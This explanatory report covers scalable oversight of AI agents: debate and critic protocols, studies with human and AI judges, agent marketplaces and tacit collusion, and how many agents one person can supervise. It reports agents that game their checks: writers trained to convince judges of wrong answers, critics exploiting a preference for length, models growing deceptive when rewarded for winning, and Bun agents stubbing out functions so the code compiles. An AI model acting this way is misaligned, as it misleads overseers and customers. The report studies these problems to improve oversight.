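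Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part where she says Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that part in the same way. If neither agent can find a mistake in the probabilities, Bob wins. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of the two claims a probability of 50%, and Alice couldn't show that either figure was wrong without knowing more about the factors.

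Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with a comparable amount of computing. They revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem. This protection also lets Bob defeat some true arguments. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but if each has 99%, it has only about 37%. The judge can't rely on an argument when small changes in the estimates change the conclusion's probability so much, so the protocol rejects it. An honest Alice has to find a sturdier argument, such as overlapping tests that would still be convincing if one were unreliable.

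### Experiments with judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early result. Human judges answered questions about science fiction stories that they couldn't read but the AI debaters could. Software marked which of the debaters' quotes came from the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

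Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran similar comparisons in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using nine sets of questions and weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. But when the judge already had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Part of the benefit for Khan and colleagues' judges therefore probably came from seeing quotes from a text they couldn't read.

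Three later studies used human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 judge claims about it after reading arguments that cited sources. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had 192 people answer questions about law, medicine and an invented language. All of them could question an AI, and half first read its arguments for both answers. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues) tested how people judged unfamiliar scientific and technological developments after reading short arguments, with no source text.

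| Study | How often the single adviser was wrong | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after seeing both sides | Accuracy with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 50% | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 51% | 63% and 61% | 70% | 60% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 25% | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Carro and colleagues | About 50% | 41% and 51% | 58% | 49% |

Where the third column has two figures, the first is for the debate group and the second for the group with an adviser.

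The results from Carro and colleagues are weaker than they look. Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, but the debate group started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The percentages correspond to only about 92 judgements with debate and 80 with an adviser, so the final accuracy of 58% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the final gap between the two groups could easily be chance. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

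In three of the four studies, the adviser was wrong about half the time, and a firm would hardly pay for such an adviser. The figures that Rahman and colleagues report make it possible to estimate how much this matters. People were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, and about 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser is right in a share a of cases, then:

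accuracy = 0.84 × a + 0.37 × (1 − a)

This reaches the 70% that people achieved with debate when a, the adviser's accuracy, is also about 70%. With a more accurate adviser, people would have done better than with debate, provided they responded to it in the same way.

Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic AI adviser, which gave the answer it preferred and was right on three questions out of four. People who first saw arguments for both answers were not significantly more accurate overall than people who did not. They did better when the AI was wrong, but this was largely offset by doing worse when it was right. Neither group beat the AI's own 75%, so always accepting its answer would have worked at least as well. The AI was GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and a stronger one might argue better for both right and wrong answers.

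Debate therefore does better than an adviser that is as likely to mislead as to help, but none of these studies shows that people do better with debate than with a single AI that gives its best answer. Supporters of debate can fairly reply that Kenton and colleagues deliberately used an adviser that is wrong half the time to represent the worst case, in which people's feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An AI that is usually right about invoices may still mislead its overseers when it has something to gain, and its past accuracy wouldn't reveal that.

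Evidence also conflicts on whether the truth is easier to defend. Khan and colleagues selected debaters' arguments for persuasiveness and found that this helped the honest side more, so judges became more accurate. With a single adviser, selecting for persuasiveness made judges less accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), being right helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. When people were unsure of the answer, AI was about equally persuasive for true and false claims. Those conversations involved one AI and no opponent, so they don't show that debate fails, but they suggest that its benefits depend on an opponent good enough to find the lie and on evidence the judge can check.

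AI judges would be cheaper than people, but the results so far are mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

### One agent writes and another finds faults

Most work may not need a full debate. In a lighter version, one agent does the work and a second, the critic, looks for faults. The critic doesn't have to defend a rival answer and can agree that the work is correct.

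In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this with programming and logic problems. A weaker AI judge saw each problem and a stronger model's answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard a critic as well as the stronger model's defence of its answer than when it heard the defence alone, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairings. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

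The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once the critic had spoken, summarising the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a set of mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier found that debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions, partly because judges tended to endorse a plausible argument when both agents were wrong.

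A critic may be more valuable during training, when an agent has many chances to learn how to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer. For example, if six votes were for the writer, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never learned the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could check the results against them.

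Without a critic, the writer's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because the writer had learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed close to its peak. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

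The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a complicated fault. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

These studies had no human judges, but they suggest what a person's job would be. The critic should have to name a fault that can be checked, such as an input that makes a program fail. The person should then run the program with that input, rather than read the two agents' statements and choose the more convincing one. It would also make sense to reward the critic only for faults the person confirms, and to penalise false alarms.

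Suppose an agent has matched 10,000 invoices and got 1% of them wrong. A critic agent flags 200, and a clerk who checks them finds and corrects 80 mistakes. A random sample of 200 would contain about two. The other 20 mistakes get through, and the clerk can't tell from the flags how many were missed, so the clerk should also check a few invoices that the critic didn't flag. The critic is more useful if it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first agent, which is hard to arrange with similar models.

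These methods are still unproven in ordinary use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Agents that compete for customers

In a debate, the agents compete to convince a judge who wants the truth, but when agents buy, sell or negotiate, each works for somebody who wants a good deal. Suppose three suppliers' agents compete to sell desks, and one wins more orders by describing a thin oak veneer as "solid oak". The buyers complain weeks later. If the agent's owner trains it to win orders, the training rewards the false description, even if the owner never wanted it to lie.

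El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found this pattern in simulations where they trained models to win over an audience:

| What the models competed for | Gain | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% higher vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

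This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The increases are relative, so a rise of 188.6% could mean going from 1% of posts to about 3%, or from 20% to 58%. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers can return goods, leave reviews and sue. But the result is a good reason not to rely on an instruction to be honest when the reward depends only on winning.

Researchers can study such problems in an artificial market before anybody loses money. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes Microsoft's open-source software for doing this. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, possibly negotiate, and pay, while other agents represent the businesses. The customers and businesses are invented, so researchers can measure how much each side gains and how easily one agent manipulates another.

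Competition can also fail because the agents stop competing. Suppose two sellers' agents offer the same desk, which costs each seller £300, and customers buy ten a day from whoever is cheaper. If both charge £400, they share the sales and each earns £500 a day. An agent that cuts its price to £399 sells all ten and earns £990 that day. If the other agent responds and the price falls to £310 and stays there, each earns only £50 a day.

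Let δ be the chance, each day, that the market continues for another day. Keeping the high price is worthwhile if:

500 / (1 − δ) ≥ 990 + 50 × δ / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 490/940, or about 52%. Two agents that set prices to earn the most over time could therefore both settle on £400 without exchanging a message. Economists call this tacit collusion, and customers pay £90 more per desk than they would in the price war. The arithmetic shows that tacit collusion can be profitable, but we can't tell from it how often AI agents will collude.

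### Human controls on agents' deals

The office manager who buys the desks can again set a spending limit in advance for software to enforce, and the buying agent may not need to know the figure. If the agent knows the limit, it might mention it during a negotiation, and the seller would have no reason to ask for less. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a similar concern about debate, where an agent can be honest and follow the rules but still reveal information it should have kept private.

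Disclosure makes deception easier to catch. Each agent should state whom it represents and whether anyone pays it a commission. A seller's agent should also list the material, price, tax and delivery date in separate fields, so that the buyer's software can check them against the invoice and a person can check them against the desk. A false entry of "solid oak" is much harder to excuse than a vague phrase in a sales pitch.

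When two firms' agents negotiate, the shared record of their messages must also be outside either firm's control. If the supplier's agent promised free delivery and the invoice charges £200 for it, the manager can settle the matter by checking the record. The record should show the final terms separately, because few managers will read a hundred messages to find them.

For an expensive purchase, the manager should have the power to void the deal, for example within 24 hours and before the supplier ships. The supplier has to agree to this beforehand, since a buyer can't simply cancel a binding contract because its agent made a mistake. Frequent cancellations also have to cost the buyer something, or its agent could reserve desks from ten suppliers and cancel nine of the orders.

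None of these controls would reveal tacit collusion to someone reviewing a single purchase. A price of £400 looks ordinary, the seller's description is accurate, and the record contains no agreement. To detect collusion, someone has to compare prices with costs over time and check whether prices fall when a new supplier enters the market. That is usually a job for a competition authority or the marketplace operator.

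The operator can also make collusion harder by hiding each seller's prices from its rivals for a while. If rivals take ten days to discover a price cut, the agent that made it can earn £990 a day for all ten. Keeping the price at £400 is then worthwhile only if δ¹⁰ is at least 52%, so δ must be about 94% or more. Customers still need to see the prices, so this works best with sealed bids, where each seller sends its offer only to the buyer.

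## How many agents one person can supervise

An office manager can read the final terms of one agent's purchase and void the deal if something looks wrong. If ten agents are buying at once, several may need the manager within the same 15 minutes, so the firm has to decide how many agents one person should supervise. Engineers faced the same question with robots and drones, and their formula is a useful starting point, although AI agents don't fit some of its assumptions.

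### The formula from robot supervision

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work before it needs a person again. Let T be that time and C the time each contact takes. While one agent works alone, the person can attend to the others. With N agents, the person gets back to the first one just in time if:

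(N − 1) × C = T

N = T / C + 1

If an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and each contact takes 3 minutes, one person can supervise 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 agents. The person spends the first 3 minutes with agent A and the next 12 with B, C, D and E, then returns to A as its 12 minutes run out. Each agent takes 3 minutes in every 15, or 20% of the person's time, so five agents take all of it.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) relates the time a person has for other robots to both the robot's autonomy and the interface design. Doubling the time each agent can work alone, from 12 to 24 minutes, raises the number of agents one person can supervise from five to nine. Halving the time the person spends on each contact, from 3 minutes to 1.5, has the same effect, but shorter contact helps only if the person still notices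 as much.

### Waiting for attention

The formula assumes that every agent gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time that drones spend waiting. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or because the operator hasn't yet realised that it needs help. If W is the average wait per contact, then:

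N = T / (C + W) + 1

With 3 minutes of waiting, the number of agents falls from five to 12 / (3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

In one simulation, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The cut was still 36% in a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, which should have left few queues. A 36% cut would reduce five agents to about three. Putting a person on the loop instead of in it therefore saves some attention, but the person still has to keep up with what the agents are doing.

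The wait also depends on the number of agents. Suppose the 12 minutes and the 3 minutes are only averages, and the actual times vary at random. A standard queueing model then gives these results:

| Agents | Share of the person's time taken up | Average wait for attention | Agents at work at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | none | 0.8 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes | 2.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes | 3.2 |
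| 8 | 97% | 9.8 minutes | 3.9 |
| 10 | 99% | 15.2 minutes | 4.0 |

Going from five agents to ten raises the average number working at any time by less than one, and makes each request wait about four times as long. The model also assumes that agents run into trouble independently. If a website that all ten rely on goes down, they all need help at once, and the last one waits 27 minutes.

### Switching tasks and reviewing more work

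A drone operator moves between similar vehicles on one map. Somebody supervising AI agents may go from a supplier contract to a database to a travel booking, and each time has to recall what the agent was asked to do and find out how far it has got. There is also more to review after an agent has worked for longer. Let s be the time it takes to switch and catch up, and r the minutes of review for each minute the agent worked alone:

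C = s + r × T

With the invented values s = 2 minutes and r = 0.25, the formula gives very different numbers from those for a fixed 3-minute contact:

| Time the agent works alone | Agents, if every contact takes 3 minutes | Length of contact, if review grows | Agents, if review grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 5 | 5 minutes | 3.4 |
| 1 hour | 21 | 17 minutes | 4.5 |
| 8 hours | 161 | 122 minutes | 4.9 |

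The number in the last column stays below 1/r + 1, which is 5 here, however long the agents work alone. Longer unattended work reduces the time spent switching between agents, but not the time needed to review each hour of work. To supervise more than five agents, the person has to review faster or leave some of the work unread.

Review can take longer than the work itself. In the GDPval test described earlier, GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and experts took 109 minutes to review the result. The formula then gives 4.5 / 109 + 1, or about 1.04 agents. While an expert reviews one result, the agent could produce 24 more, so a second agent would only add to the results waiting for review.

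### Why a time horizon isn't a time to leave an agent alone

The best-known measure of how much agents can do is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

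The 27 hours describe how hard the task is for a person, not how long an agent works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. An agent nine times faster would finish a 27-hour task in 3 hours, and about half of such attempts would fail. Using 27 hours as the time alone would therefore overstate how many agents one person could supervise, giving 541 with 3-minute contacts.

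Rerunning a task may not help either. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor would therefore gain more from learning which tasks the agent can't do than from checking every task equally.

METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, and software can score them. In January, METR (2026) cautioned that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Estimating a horizon at 99% reliability would take around 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths.

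Longer time horizons don't necessarily let one person supervise proportionally more agents. METR points out that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more human work. If the time an agent works alone doubles from 12 to 24 minutes and the time each contact takes doubles from 3 to 6, the formula still gives five agents. Equal multiples of the horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

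How long a firm can safely leave an agent alone depends on what the agent can do in that time. An agent that drafts a report can run all night, because the draft has no effect until somebody reads it. But an agent with access to the bank account could pay a fraudster in its first minute, whatever its time horizon.

### Two large rewrites with one main supervisor

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, supervised about 64 agents at once, far more than the formula seems to allow. Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

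If Sumner had spent 3 minutes with each agent in turn, every agent would have had to work alone for over three hours between contacts. Instead, the agents ran in up to four automated workflows of 16, and Sumner supervised the workflows. Within them, one agent wrote or fixed code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The work went through several kinds of check:

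| Who or what checked | What it checked |
|---|---|
| Compiler | Whether the code was valid Rust (at one stage it listed about 16,000 errors) |
| Existing test suite | Whether the new program behaved like the old one, with over a million checks on each of the three systems Sumner reports |
| Reviewing agents | Every line, without seeing the writing agent's reasoning |
| Sumner | The translation guide, much of the code next to the original, whether the reviewing agents were catching mistakes, and whether the tests were really running |

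The new version came to about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful reading, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, roughly a working year. Sumner read samples and spent the rest of the time correcting the process that produced the code. For example, when told to make the code compile, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewing agents should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. This one correction reached all the agents, and the problem stopped within hours.

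Sumner also ran small trials before committing. The agents translated three files before starting on all 1,448, and after the merge the new version went out as a preview before the official release.

The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the Zig code also carried out a necessary step. Rust omits the matching check from the version users receive, so that version skipped the step. Such a mistake is hard to spot when comparing the code line by line, and the development version worked normally. The number of known regressions doesn't show how many others remain. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, and says so in the post.

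GitHub took a more gradual approach when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the company moved it to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Old and new code ran side by side, so GitHub could keep releasing updates. GitHub made the changes in 128 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), with automated tests and human review.

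Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, but that engineer had a team's support. The average pull request contained at least 6,250 lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading every pull request in full would take about 110 hours a week, nearly three people's full-time work. So either several people shared the reading or the reviewers read selectively.

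GitHub's approach gave people 128 chances to stop a bad change, while Bun's put nearly everything into one merge. Sumner preferred to change everything at once because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. That choice was reasonable for Bun because its tests didn't depend on the programming language. A project with weaker tests would have more reason to copy GitHub.

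Both companies sell coding agents, and both cases are successes that they chose to publicise. The task was also unusually well defined, because the old program showed what the new one should do. Someone designing a new product with 64 agents would have no existing program to test it against.

### People who run several agents at once

Working with several agents is already normal in some jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that they are contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI also says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

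These measures count output, which would also rise if people accepted more work without checking it. OpenAI expects research overall to speed up less than the figures for code and experiments imply, because other bottlenecks remain.

In the test of Magentic-UI described earlier, people ran three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 results they completed were wrong. But nobody did the same tasks one at a time, so divided attention may not have caused the errors. A better experiment would randomly assign people to supervise one, three or six agents on similar tasks, and record how many planted errors they catch, how long agents wait and how much correct work gets finished.

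### Checking a sample

Once agents produce more than a person can read, the person can check a sample. By the sampling formula given earlier, if 1% of outputs are bad, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. But if there are 10,000 outputs, 100 of them are bad, and on average the sample contains one while the other 99 go unchecked. A clean sample is also weak evidence of good work, because even if 3% of outputs were bad, 100 random checks would find none about 5% of the time.

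A sample is more useful if a bad item leads to action on the rest. A firm could hold each day's payments until the clerk has checked 100 of them, and send the whole batch for a fuller review if any are wrong. About 10% of batches would go to fuller review at an error rate of 0.1%, and more than 99% at a rate of 5%. The method only works while the firm can still stop or reverse the payments.

The clerk can also choose what to check by how much harm an error would do. Suppose the 10,000 payments divide as follows:

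| Size of payment | Number | Bad payments | Average loss from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over £5,000 | 500 | 5 | £10,000 |
| £5,000 or less | 9,500 | 95 | £50 |

The bad payments would cost £54,750 in total. If the clerk recognises every bad payment, checking 100 payments at random finds one bad payment and prevents a loss of about £550, on average. Checking 100 of the large payments instead also finds one bad payment on average, but prevents a loss of £10,000. Checking all 500 large payments prevents a loss of £50,000, or 91% of the total, although 95 of the 100 bad payments still go out.

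More generally, the clerk should start with the payments where the chance of an error multiplied by its cost is highest. The clerk should still check some small payments at random, because their error rate may change. If the rate rose from 1% to 10%, a random sample of 20 would include at least one bad payment 88% of the time. The software should also add up payments to the same supplier, because otherwise an agent could keep a £9,000 bill out of the group of large payments by splitting it into three.

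### When to limit the number of agents

Sampling by severity requires a way to tell in advance which errors would be serious. That is easy with payments, because each has an amount. With contracts it is much harder, since one missing word in a routine clause could cost more than everything else in the document. If any output could do serious, irreversible harm and only a full reading would reveal it, the firm should limit the number of agents to what people can review:

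number of agents = review time available / (outputs per agent × time per review)

Suppose a lawyer has six hours a day for review, each agent drafts four contracts a day, and each contract takes 30 minutes to check. The lawyer can then supervise at most 360 / (4 × 30) = 3 agents. With six agents, 12 contracts a day would go unread, or 60 in a five-day week. The lawyer would be under pressure to skim them, and approval fatigue would make that worse.

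Limiting the amount of unreviewed work may be better than fixing the number of agents. For example, the software could stop assigning new contracts whenever three are waiting for the lawyer. The agents would get through more contracts on days when the work is simple and sit idle when it is difficult. Idle agents cost little compared with an hour of the lawyer's time, so a firm shouldn't aim to keep them busy.

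A firm can look for its own limit by adding agents one at a time until supervisors start to miss more planted errors. It would need about 60 planted errors at each number of agents to reliably distinguish a 90% catch rate from a 70% one. A firm with only one or two supervisors may never collect that many, so it would do better to start with fewer agents than the formula allows.
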